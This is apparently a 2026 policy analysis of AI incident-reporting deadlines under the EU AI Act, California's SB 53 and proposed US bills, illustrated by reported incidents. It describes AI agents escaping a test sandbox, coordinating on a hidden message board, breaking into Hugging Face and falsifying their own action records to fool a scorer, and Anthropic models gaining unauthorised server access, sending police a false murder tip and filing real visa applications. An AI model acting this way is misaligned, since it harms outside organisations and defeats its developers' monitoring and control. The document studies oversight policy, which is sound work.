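A signatory that took eight days to report a serious breach would have broken its commitment under the Code. To fine the company, however, the Commission would have to show that it had violated the Act because eight days was an undue delay. The Code makes this much easier, because the company had accepted that five days was enough. A company that hadn't signed could argue that eight days was prompt in the circumstances, though it would have to explain its own standard to the AI Office. The Act also lets the Commission take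 commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine, which gives companies a reason to sign.

OpenAI and Anthropic are both signatories (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral also signed in the summer of 2025. Meta announced in July 2025 that it wouldn't sign. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the deadlines. The Commission's first list of signatories, from August 2025, included no major Chinese developer. Meta and the Chinese companies must still file reports under Article 55 if they offer models with systemic risk in the EU, but they haven't agreed to any particular number of days.

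### The separate duty for high-risk systems

Article 73 of the Act sets separate deadlines that are easy to confuse with the Code's. It covers high-risk AI systems, meaning those the Act treats as especially dangerous to health, safety or fundamental rights, such as software that sorts job applicants or ranks emergency calls. Their providers report to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident happened, rather than to the AI Office.

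| | Article 55 and the Code | Article 73 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Covers | General-purpose models with systemic risk | High-risk AI systems |
| Critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | No separate deadline |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm | 15 days | 15 days |
| Outer limit runs from | Awareness that the model was involved | Awareness of the serious incident |
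| Source of the deadlines | Voluntary code | The Act itself |

Article 73 also sets a two-day deadline for reporting a "widespread infringement", roughly a breach of EU law that harms people in several member states.

One death could require two reports. If a company uses another developer's model to build a system that ranks emergency calls, and a patient dies after the system marks a heart attack as minor, the company would report the death to its national authority. The model's developer would also report the death to the AI Office after learning that its model was involved. Each would have up to ten days, but the two periods could start weeks apart.

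The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Amendments to the Act in 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts. Until the rules apply, Article 73 covers practically nothing. After that, a company that misses a deadline could be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins.

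The Commission's most detailed guidance covers the reporting duty in Article 73, even though that duty has been postponed. The consultation draft (European Commission, 2025) expressly excludes reports under Article 55. Developers of frontier models, whose Article 55 duty already applies, have the Code, the template and the non-binding guidelines instead.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission couldn't penalise a provider for ignoring Article 55 until 2 August 2026, a year after the article began to apply. The AI Office can now demand information, obtain access to a model, run its own evaluations and require a provider to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model's availability in the EU or require the provider to withdraw or recall it. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum fine for a company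 with €20 billion in annual sales is therefore €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

Recalling a model may achieve less than it seems to. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider can say it has shut down the model and is using a different one. Pandit would rather have regulators specify what companies must do to prevent the next incident, such as restricting a model's internet access until they have fixed the safety problem.

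The Commission sent its first formal requests for information to providers of the most advanced models around the world. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, described the requests on 9 October. They covered outside evaluation, monitoring after release, and the security of models, including whether models run in environments they can't break out of. Incident reporting is not among these topics, although a provider would find many of the incidents it has to report through monitoring.

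Some evidence suggests that the reporting duty isn't producing many reports. In September, independent researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. OpenAI had notified the AI Office of the Hugging Face break-in, but a Commission spokesperson confirmed that it had filed no report on RubyGems, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. It also had not reported an incident in which its agents used a German-language website as an improvised discussion forum. Euractiv concluded that OpenAI might be interpreting "serious incident" fairly narrowly.

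Soares says the Act required the missing RubyGems report. Euractiv notes that the law isn't entirely clear about how severe an incident has to be to require a report, and this more cautious account is better supported. OpenAI says that its agents used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it couldn't confirm the claim that they tried to exploit a security flaw. If OpenAI is right, it is hard to see which of the Act's four harms occurred. The AI Office could hardly check this before September, though, because outsiders discovered the incident four months after it happened.

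### Models that are still in testing

An incident that causes serious harm may fall outside the Act if it happens during a test. As IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains, the Act excludes models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. The exclusion appears in both the definition of a general-purpose model and the article on the Act's scope.

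Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He thinks an agent that escapes from a test hasn't been "put into service" in any normal sense, and that the drafters never envisaged the problem. An unnamed Commission official told Euronews that the Commission wouldn't enforce the Act in the testing phase, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Bot Mutiny, a site that tracks incidents involving AI agents, recounts both positions in *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

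The Commission told Soares, more broadly, that a provider's duties to assess and reduce risk apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its large pre-training run. These two statements are hard to reconcile. If the duties apply from pre-training, a developer can breach them even if no model escapes. If enforcement depends on an effect in the EU, the same containment failure falls to the AI Office when the agent breaks into a server in Paris, but perhaps not when the server is in Toronto.

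The text of the Act gives some support to each side. The European Commission's *Recital 115* refers to serious incidents caused by the "development or use" of a model, which suggests that the drafters had development in mind. A recital can help a court interpret an article, but it can't override one. The exclusion also has an exception for testing "in real world conditions", but that phrase normally means a planned trial outside the laboratory, so it is a poor fit for an agent that gets out by accident.

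Whether the exclusion applies depends largely on which model was being tested. If a developer already sells a model and tests another copy of it, the model is on the market and the exclusion looks weak. The question is harder for a model the developer has never released. Scannell's reading is most persuasive there, but it would also leave the most capable models unregulated during the months when only their developers can use them. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that companies can't assume a model they keep in-house is outside the Act, and notes that a research model OpenAI used only internally had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face break-in. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there is no clear consensus. Gori said the Act is a product law built around concepts such as "placing on the market",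 and these models hadn't formally entered any market.

### The expected investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission may soon have to defend its view in a formal case. In October, the AI Office asked OpenAI about the Hugging Face break-in and Anthropic about a model that gained unauthorised access to three organisations during testing. Both companies had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's account of the Euronews report. The office wanted more detail on the breaches and whether they had affected any EU-based organisations.

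Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or slip to January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). As of 6 December, the Commission had not announced a formal investigation of either company.

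Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Under Article 55, assessing risk and reporting incidents are separate duties, so the Commission could fine either company without deciding whether it had to report a breach or whether the five-day deadline applied.

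## The Hugging Face break-in tested against each law

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California had the only frontier AI reporting law in force in the United States at the time, and its officials concluded that OpenAI didn't have to report the break-in. Either of the two federal bills would have required a report. The EU's rules probably did require one, and OpenAI seems to have told the European Commission by 21 July, the day after it connected the break-in to its own agents.

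### What happened

The test measured how well models can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to see the models' full ability, and it intended each agent to work alone without internet access. But the agents found a way to leave one another messages on an internal service, and then found a way to reach the internet. About 1,200 agents joined this message board and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

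Many of the agents had impossible tasks, and they were trying to cheat by finding out from Hugging Face how the test's automated scorer worked. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from a set of 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved. The break-in didn't help, because the agents had already worked out answers that the scorer would have accepted.

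According to the technical report from OpenAI, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Most of the dates below come from the same report:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 12 May | During a training run, an agent leaves the first message, asking other agents for a missing file |
| 26 May | Agents get onto the internet without permission; around this time, an OpenAI team notices the messages and some of the internet access |
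| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; responders trace the activity to the hacking test, but on-call staff advise that OpenAI needn't stop it |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken administrator-level control of the internal service |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests after making repairs |
| 8 July | Agents get back onto the internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
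| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a break-in by an AI agent that it can't identify |
| 19 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems starts a new investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in and informs Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its role publicly |
| 10 August | California legislators hold a hearing |
| 26 August | OpenAI and METR publish their reports |

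Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement before announcing it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) called the break-in "an unprecedented cyber incident" and said its findings were preliminary.

The outside investigation did not cover most of what a regulator would need to know about timing. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI limited them to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excludes the sightings in May and the week when the company discovered the break-in. The scope also excluded OpenAI's own investigation and its repairs.

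OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, although METR stated that nothing important to the conclusions had been removed except where noted. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It also acknowledged that concern about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators had affected some of its editing decisions.

The public therefore has only OpenAI's word for when its staff noticed each problem. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that what the company knew and when was still an open question. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation and could use his subpoena power to find out.

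### Which rules covered it

| Law or bill | In force in July 2026? | Did it cover the break-in? | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | No, according to the state | Nobody was injured |
| New York and Illinois | No, from 1 January 2027 | Probably not | Same definition as California |
| FRONTIER Act | No, a bill | Yes | Covers loss of control without injury |
| Moran bill | No, a bill | Yes | Covers getting round safeguards and unauthorised access |
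| EU AI Act and Code | Yes, but without fines until 2 August | Probably | One of the models was already on the market |

At the August hearing, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told legislators that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. This is clearly right for most of the law's definition. The agents had escaped OpenAI's control, but a loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone. The same condition applies to unauthorised access to model weights. Neither company has disclosed anything that suggests a catastrophe as the law defines it.

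The deception category is harder to rule out. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. METR found that agents had researched how to falsify or delete the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained falsified entries. The law's exception for tests probably doesn't apply, because OpenAI designed the test to elicit hacking, not false records.

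The case is arguable because some of the agents were learning to falsify their records while hundreds of them were attacking another company, and OpenAI itself called the incident a "warning shot". But an official could reasonably conclude that cheating on a test doesn't demonstrate a risk of catastrophe. All the falsification that METR saw was small in scale, and the agents were trying to fool a scorer, which may not count as monitoring. METR published its findings 16 days after Snow's testimony, so the state may not have had them when it reached its conclusion.

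This category is easy to miss because published summaries of the law leave it out. The California State Assembly's briefing paper for the hearing, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), describes the duty as covering incidents that result in death, injury or more than $1 billion in damage. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* also omits deception, and makes the common mistake of saying that the law excludes everything that happens in a safety evaluation.

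A spokesperson for the state's Office of Emergency Services later defended the result more generally, telling Mission Local that the law isn't meant to require a report of "every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company". That principle is sensible: an AI safety office doesn't need to hear about criminals stealing an AI company's payroll records. But it doesn't fit this case well, because the company's own models carried out the attack.

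Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan was less satisfied, telling the hearing it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Compliance is difficult to check because the law covers so few events that a company may file no reports whether or not it complies.

### The laws and bills that weren't in force

The result would have been the same under the New York and Illinois laws, because they use almost the same definition as California's. It would probably have been different under New York's original text, which covered a model acting in ways no user had requested, without requiring an injury, as long as the incident provided evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. If Governor Hochul hadn't replaced that text in March, it would have been in force in July, with its 72-hour deadline. Scott Wiener believes that SB 1047, his vetoed bill, would also have covered the break-in.

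The legislators behind the three state laws are Wiener, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois. According to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026), they called on developers on 4 September to negotiate a pact on the pace of development, with independent verification. They didn't see the pact as a replacement for laws, but they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act.

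The FRONTIER Act's sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI's announcement. The bill would have given OpenAI 72 hours to report the break-in, which is a very clear example of a loss of control.

Under the Moran bill, the agents' behaviour would have fallen into category (A), which includes attempts to get round safeguards or gain unauthorised access. The bill excludes some behaviour in tests, but OpenAI would have had to meet all four conditions, and it would have failed at least two:

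- The test alone must have drawn out the behaviour, but agents had already got onto the internet during training runs in May and June.
- The designers must have meant to elicit behaviour of that kind. OpenAI meant to measure hacking inside a closed environment, and describes what the agents did as unintended.

It is also doubtful that the incident meets the condition that the model isn't in production deployment. One of the two models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale, although the agents used a version with fewer safeguards. OpenAI's best argument would concern the remaining condition, that the behaviour doesn't indicate what the model would do in deployment, since OpenAI maintains that the test settings didn't reflect its products.

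The cyber capability category, which has no exclusion for tests, would probably also have required a report. The models found previously unknown flaws and combined them to break into a real company, which is strong evidence that they could enable serious attacks.

The other model, a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, caused most of the damage. If the Secretary of Commerce had designated models by name, that model might not have been on the list. OpenAI would still have had to report what GPT-5.6 Sol did, but it could have argued that it didn't have to report the larger part of the attack.

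Congress couldn't have passed the bill in time for it to apply to the break-in. Even if it had become law on 25 June, the day Moran introduced it, the Secretary would have had until 22 December to write the regulations.

### The EU and the unreleased model

The break-in was a serious cybersecurity breach on any ordinary reading, so the Code's five-day deadline fits it. Apart from doubts about that deadline's legal basis, the main question is whether the AI Act applies to a test.

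Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, concludes that the break-in probably falls outside the reporting duty because OpenAI was testing the model internally and hadn't released it. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, reaches the opposite conclusion about this incident but warns that future ones may not be reportable.

I think GPT-5.6 Sol's involvement makes the case for reporting stronger than the case against it. European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* points out that the model was available in Europe, so its provider already had duties under the Act. According to OpenAI's technical report, GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the attack. One agent using it ran code on a Hugging Face server, and another copied data from a private dataset into a public one. The Act regulates models, and removing some safeguards for testing doesn't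 obviously create a new model, although OpenAI could answer that the tested version differed from the product.

If OpenAI had tested only the research model that week, Küsters' reading would be much stronger, and OpenAI might have had no duty to report the attack even if it had been just as serious. Küsters suggests that the Commission use the Code or its guidance to clarify how companies should report incidents from pre-release tests, and notes that aviation accident investigators cover test flights as well as ordinary ones. MLex (2026) reported in September that the incidents had prompted lawmakers and legal experts to ask whether the EU should update the Act itself.

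On 31 July, a Commission official told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed the Commission of their incidents before these became public, according to Foo, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. For the Hugging Face break-in, that means OpenAI informed the Commission by 21 July. If the five days started on 20 July, when OpenAI made the connection, they ended on 25 July. The official also expected the companies to report more information later, so it isn't clear when OpenAI submitted everything that the Code requires in an initial report.

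The filing date is also undisclosed in another case. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that the Commission confirmed receiving a report on the German-language website that OpenAI's agents had used as a discussion forum. This conflicts with Euractiv's account that OpenAI hadn't reported the incident. The Commission wouldn't tell reporters when the report arrived, so outsiders can't check whether OpenAI filed it "without undue delay".

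### When the report would have been due

For the Hugging Face break-in, the date on which the clock starts matters much more than the length of the window. The table leaves aside whether each law covered the event, and just counts the days:

| Clock starts | 72 hours | 5 days | 7 days | 15 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 26 May, a team notices unauthorised internet access | 29 May | 31 May | 2 June | 10 June |
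| 27 June, OpenAI links an alert to the test | 30 June | 2 July | 4 July | 12 July |
| 5 July, responders find that agents control an internal service | 8 July | 10 July | 12 July | 20 July |
| 16 July, Hugging Face announces the break-in | 19 July | 21 July | 23 July | 31 July |
| 20 July, OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in | 23 July | 25 July | 27 July | 4 August |
| 21 July, OpenAI announces its role | 24 July | 26 July | 28 July | 5 August |

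Cutting the reporting window from 15 days to 72 hours brings the report forward by 12 days, while starting it on 26 May instead of 21 July brings the report forward by 56 days.

For the break-in itself, the deadlines would most naturally run from 20 July. By the next day, OpenAI knew enough to publish a much fuller account than the "short and plain statement" California requires, so it could have met any of them. It would also have had no reason to hide the incident for long, since Hugging Face was already investigating and had found evidence that pointed to OpenAI.

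None of the American texts would start the reporting period on 16 July, because OpenAI didn't yet know or have good reason to believe that its agents were responsible. A law that covered what a company "should have known" might, because OpenAI's responders had found agents in control of an internal service 11 days earlier and Hugging Face was now describing an attack by an autonomous AI agent. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data.

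If the deadline had been counted from one of the earlier dates, a report could have arrived before the break-in. Even a 15-day deadline counted from 26 May would have fallen a month before the agents reached Hugging Face's servers. California's law wouldn't have required a report, since nobody was hurt, and the EU's probably wouldn't have either. The FRONTIER Act might have, depending on whether unauthorised internet access counts as a loss of control.

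The Moran bill would probably have required a report by 2 June. Category (A) has no minimum level of seriousness, and the exclusion for evaluations wouldn't have applied to behaviour in training runs. But OpenAI could have disputed whether the company "knew" about the activity by then. OpenAI says that a team saw it in late May, but that the leaders who handled the July outage weren't aware of the message board or its significance. If only the leaders' knowledge counts, a company can postpone its deadline by failing to tell them about an incident.

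The length of the reporting window would have mattered most if the clock had started on 5 July. A 72-hour report would have been due on the evening of 8 July, a little over two days before the break-in began. A seven-day report would have been due during the break-in, and a 15-day report a week after it ended. The control of an internal service was arguably reportable under both federal bills, so this is the incident's strongest case for a 72-hour deadline.

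It isn't a very strong one, though. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, before even the shortest deadline, and the agents were back on the internet early on 8 July. To prevent the break-in, an official would have had to read the report, understand its importance and persuade OpenAI to stop the tests, all in about two days. A reporting duty would more likely have helped inside the company. Somebody writing a report for the government on 6 July would have had a reason to ask colleagues whether they had seen anything similar, and at least two groups of staff had.

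Better monitoring would have made more difference than any of these reporting deadlines. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring system it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. If that alert had come on 9 July, OpenAI could have stopped the test immediately, whereas a 72-hour report would not have been due until 12 July, when the agents were already inside Hugging Face's systems.

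### What GovAI would change

GovAI's policy brief on reporting regimes, by Zaheed Kara, uses the break-in as its main example. Its complaint about California is that the state didn't require a report at all. The EU did receive a notification, but its rules don't require an independent investigation or ensure that developers routinely share what they learn. Kara argues that future incidents could therefore reveal important safety failures without other developers ever finding out, and makes seven recommendations:

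1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
2. Cover incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable ways to trace an agent to its developer.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Test safe harbours that encourage early and candid reports.
7. Require developers to plan repairs, check that they make them, and share the lessons across the industry.

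None of these sets a number of days. The recommendation on near misses would have changed the most in this case, because it could have covered what OpenAI's staff saw in May, June and early July. It would need to define a near miss carefully. Agents that take control of an internal service should clearly qualify, but a single agent that leaves a note asking for a missing file probably shouldn't, even though that is how this incident started.

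Covering training and evaluation would settle the argument in Europe about unreleased models. It would help less in California, where the law already covers internal models and the main obstacle is the injury condition.

An independent investigation with legal powers could have examined the period that OpenAI put off limits to METR. METR also couldn't obtain a small part of the agents' communications, and some of the transcripts it had were falsified, so investigators would need a duty to preserve data that covers logs agents can't alter. Better tracing might have spared Hugging Face several days of investigating an attacker it couldn't identify.

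The proposed safe harbours are the hardest to judge from this incident. OpenAI published a long account of its failures without that protection, but much of the story was going to come out anyway, and the company now faces an investigation in California and questions from Brussels. A developer whose agents had taken over an internal service and gone no further could have kept quiet, and would have had much less reason to volunteer the same details. A safe harbour would need to get that developer to disclose, so a trial limited to incidents that outsiders have already discovered wouldn't show much about whether the protection works.

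## Anthropic's late discoveries and the White House demand for immediate disclosure

Anthropic took 72 days to notice that one of its models had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder, and another nine or ten days to tell the police. A seven-day reporting deadline counted from discovery would have shortened the delay by only two or three days. In other incidents that Anthropic disclosed between July and October 2026, most of the delay also came before the company knew that anything had happened. The White House reacted by telling developers to disclose incidents immediately, although they can only disclose incidents they have noticed.

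### Four break-ins and 481 million transcripts

Anthropic made its first disclosure on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face break-in. Straight Arrow's *Frontier AI models escaped testing safeguards as Trump weighs regulations* reports that Anthropic had reviewed its own tests and found three cases in which its model, Claude, got into other companies' systems without permission. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), all three happened during hacking tests built by the same outside partner. Claude was told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet.

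Anthropic found these cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model wrote and did in each test run. It wanted to disclose quickly, so it relied on an AI agent to search for the relevant transcripts, and the agent missed a set of them. Anthropic found them in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR. They included a fourth break-in, which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had carried out in January.

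The company then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts, many of them from tests that had nothing to do with hacking. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review. The search found the same four break-ins but no others that were as serious. Anthropic published these results on 9 September, after notifying everyone affected.

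The two disclosures worked much like an initial report and a supplemental one. The first was fast but missed one of the four break-ins, and the second corrected it. A company with a seven-day deadline will often have to choose between speed and completeness, so a law with a short first deadline should also require a later report, which California's law does not do.

It is still unclear when anyone could first have noticed the break-ins. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, Rep. Casar, a Texas Democrat, asked whether staff at the company or at Irregular, a security firm involved in the tests, had seen unexpected network traffic before 23 July. Casar had asked this in August, and complained that Anthropic's reply hadn't addressed it. The letter also asked whether anyone had collected the network logs and who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing them. The answers would matter under a rule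 like New York's, which starts the clock when a company learns facts that would support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. If an engineer had seen the traffic in June, the clock might have started then.

### The tip to Philadelphia police

According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, was running in an automated test late on 18 July. Its job was to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page described an unsolved murder and included a police tip form. Claude wrote that it might have information and recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the website contained no description of the killer. It left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form.

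Anthropic had told Claude never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not told it to avoid submitting forms. The company thinks the model was only producing example content and wasn't trying to mislead anyone.

The tip seems to have done no damage. It went to a spam folder and the police never passed it to investigators, according to *AI-generated homicide tip to Philadelphia police went to spam folder* (Wilson, 2026). The department found no sign of a breach of its systems, but it called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" the incident unacceptable and objected to an AI system presenting invented information as if it came from somebody who knew about a homicide.

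That seems like a fair complaint. If the spam filter had let the tip through, a detective could have spent weeks looking for a witness who didn't exist.

The delay was closer to three months than two. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September. According to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026), the police say the company notified them on 7 October. Anthropic says it shared the finding on 8 October, as soon as it had finished a technical review. Both dates may be right, because TechCrunch reported that the company notified the department on the 7th and met with it the next day. Anthropic published its report on 9 October.

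The technical review accounts for the nine or ten days after discovery, but Bot Mutiny's account of Anthropic's report doesn't directly explain the 72 days before it. Most likely, Anthropic wasn't looking for this kind of behaviour. Its summer searches were for break-ins, and a model filling in a public form doesn't look like a break-in. The company also turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these", which suggests that the monitoring had been inadequate.

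Anthropic has also built a tool that blocked all the disclosed cases in the company's tests. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because the company already knew what those cases looked like when it built the tool, and behaviour that nobody has seen before is harder to block.

### Twenty visa applications

The other incident involved the US State Department. Hoefer explains that a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the department's website and used it to file 20 incomplete visa applications.

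A State Department official cited in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) said that one application arrived in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them, and the official said that nobody had compromised its systems. Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September and told the department on 8 October. Axios published its story the next day.

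Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published the same day, covers models that submitted sensitive forms on real websites, but it doesn't name the State Department or any other organisation. Anthropic explained that naming the organisations could expose weaknesses in their systems and that they had asked not to be named.

The application in May is the best evidence that late detection does harm. If Anthropic had noticed it by the end of July, the company could have repaired the practice form or taken the test offline, which would probably have prevented the 19 applications in August. A shorter reporting window couldn't have prevented them, because nobody had yet discovered anything to report.

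### What a seven-day rule would have changed

The table below shows when a report would have been due under a seven-day rule that runs from discovery. Published accounts give only "late September" for Anthropic's discovery of the visa applications, so the table assumes 28 September, the day of the police tip. Ranges appear where only the month of an event is public.

| Event | Discovery | Affected organisation told | Publication | Seven-day report due | Days from event to report |
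| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Break-in by an early Claude Opus 4.6, January | August | By 9 September | 9 September | 8 August to 7 September | 189 to 249 |
| First visa application, May | Late September | 8 October | 9 October | 5 October | 127 to 157 |
| Police tip, 18 July | 28 September | 7 or 8 October | 9 October | 5 October | 79 |
| 19 more visa applications, August | Late September | 8 October | 9 October | 5 October | 35 to 65 |

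A different reporting window would have changed the total delay little. For the police tip, a 72-hour report would have been due on 1 October, 75 days after the event, and a 15-day report on 13 October, 87 days after. Anthropic's notice to the police would have met the 15-day deadline and slightly missed the seven-day one. But these deadlines are for telling a regulator, and the Moran bill would have required Anthropic to report to the Department of Commerce, not to the police.

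A law requiring developers to review the records of any test with internet access within 14 days would have achieved more. If the review worked, Anthropic would have found the police tip by 1 August and reported it by 8 August, 58 days sooner than under the seven-day rule alone. It would have found the first visa application by 14 June, well before the other 19.

Such a rule would be expensive, and automated reviews can miss things, as Anthropic's first scan did. But the company searched 481 million transcripts and published the results less than six weeks after the start of August, so reviews on this scale are possible. OpenAI's August proposal to California also included a duty to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation.

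A reporting deadline that starts at discovery also gives companies a reason not to look. After Anthropic searched its records and disclosed what it found, the police publicly criticized the company and the White House warned it. A developer that never searched would have had nothing to report, so it would have missed no deadlines. Conrad Stosz, who works at the AI oversight lab Transluce and used to run the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, welcomed Anthropic's voluntary disclosure but argued that it showed the need for credible outside verification.

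### Whether the Moran bill would have covered them

The police tip probably wouldn't have been reportable under the Moran bill. Category (A) covers attempts to deceive a model's operators, get round safeguards or gain unauthorised access. The police weren't operating the model, the form was open to the public, and Anthropic's instructions didn't prohibit submitting it. The Secretary of Commerce also might not have designated a model as small as Haiku 4.5.

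The visa applications are a closer case. The practice form may have been a safeguard to keep the model away from the real one, and the model got around it. But Anthropic could argue that a practice page that fails to load is a broken tool rather than a safeguard, and that the model was only trying to finish its task.

Some of the less publicised cases in Anthropic's October report match the bill's criteria much better. Claude Mythos Preview couldn't reach a tool it needed on a university's website, so it exploited a flaw in a script on the site to run commands on the university's server. Claude Mythos 5 found working access tokens in the settings file of a local government's property map and used them to send requests directly to the server behind the map. Both look like unauthorised access. The bill would therefore have required Anthropic to report them, while probably leaving it to decide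 whether to report the false murder tip.

Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour in the October report to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task. It considers these cases much less serious than the four break-ins and says they had minimal real-world impact. That is a reasonable judgment about damage, but if the same tendency produces both harmless workarounds and break-ins, frequent reports of the workarounds could alert a regulator before the tendency causes serious damage.

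### The demand for immediate disclosure

The federal response came from the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force that President Trump had set up at the end of September after a series of break-ins by AI agents. Anthropic contacted the Force about its incidents, and the Force's leaders replied with a statement that Curi and colleagues published on 9 October. The leaders wrote that AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair the harm. They called this "not optional" and said they would not tolerate delayed notification.

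The Force told Anthropic that it expected full transparency towards the organisations involved and the public, as well as help for anyone harmed. This part of the demand usefully goes further than the statutes and bills. A rule like this would have entitled Philadelphia's police to hear from Anthropic directly.

In most other respects, the White House demand is too vague to work well as a rule. The statement doesn't define an incident or specify whether "immediately" runs from the first suspicion, the discovery or the end of an internal review. Anthropic could say it disclosed the police tip immediately after its technical review, while the police could say the company waited more than a week. Curi and colleagues also note that the statement didn't make clear what would happen to a company that failed to disclose.

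The demand doesn't appear to have a legal basis, either. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) describes the Force as having no statutory authority and no budget. Its leaders cited "a memorandum of understanding" with the leading AI companies, apparently the one-page accord they had signed at the White House. The signatories included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk, but Microsoft and Amazon declined to sign. The accord has no penalties or timeline, and although Trump called it "morally binding", nobody can enforce it in court.

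A large AI company would still be unwise to ignore the Force. Andrew Ferguson, one of the Force's leaders, also chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which does have legal powers and has opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR over agents that escaped their test environments. This gives developers a reason to cooperate, but a company that discloses an incident to the Force is also disclosing it to an official who is already investigating the industry's incidents.

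### Emil Michael's reporting process

The Force held its first formal meeting on 15 October and assigned Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, to design a reporting process. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the system should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules) and other problems. Attendees didn't discuss any new laws or regulations.

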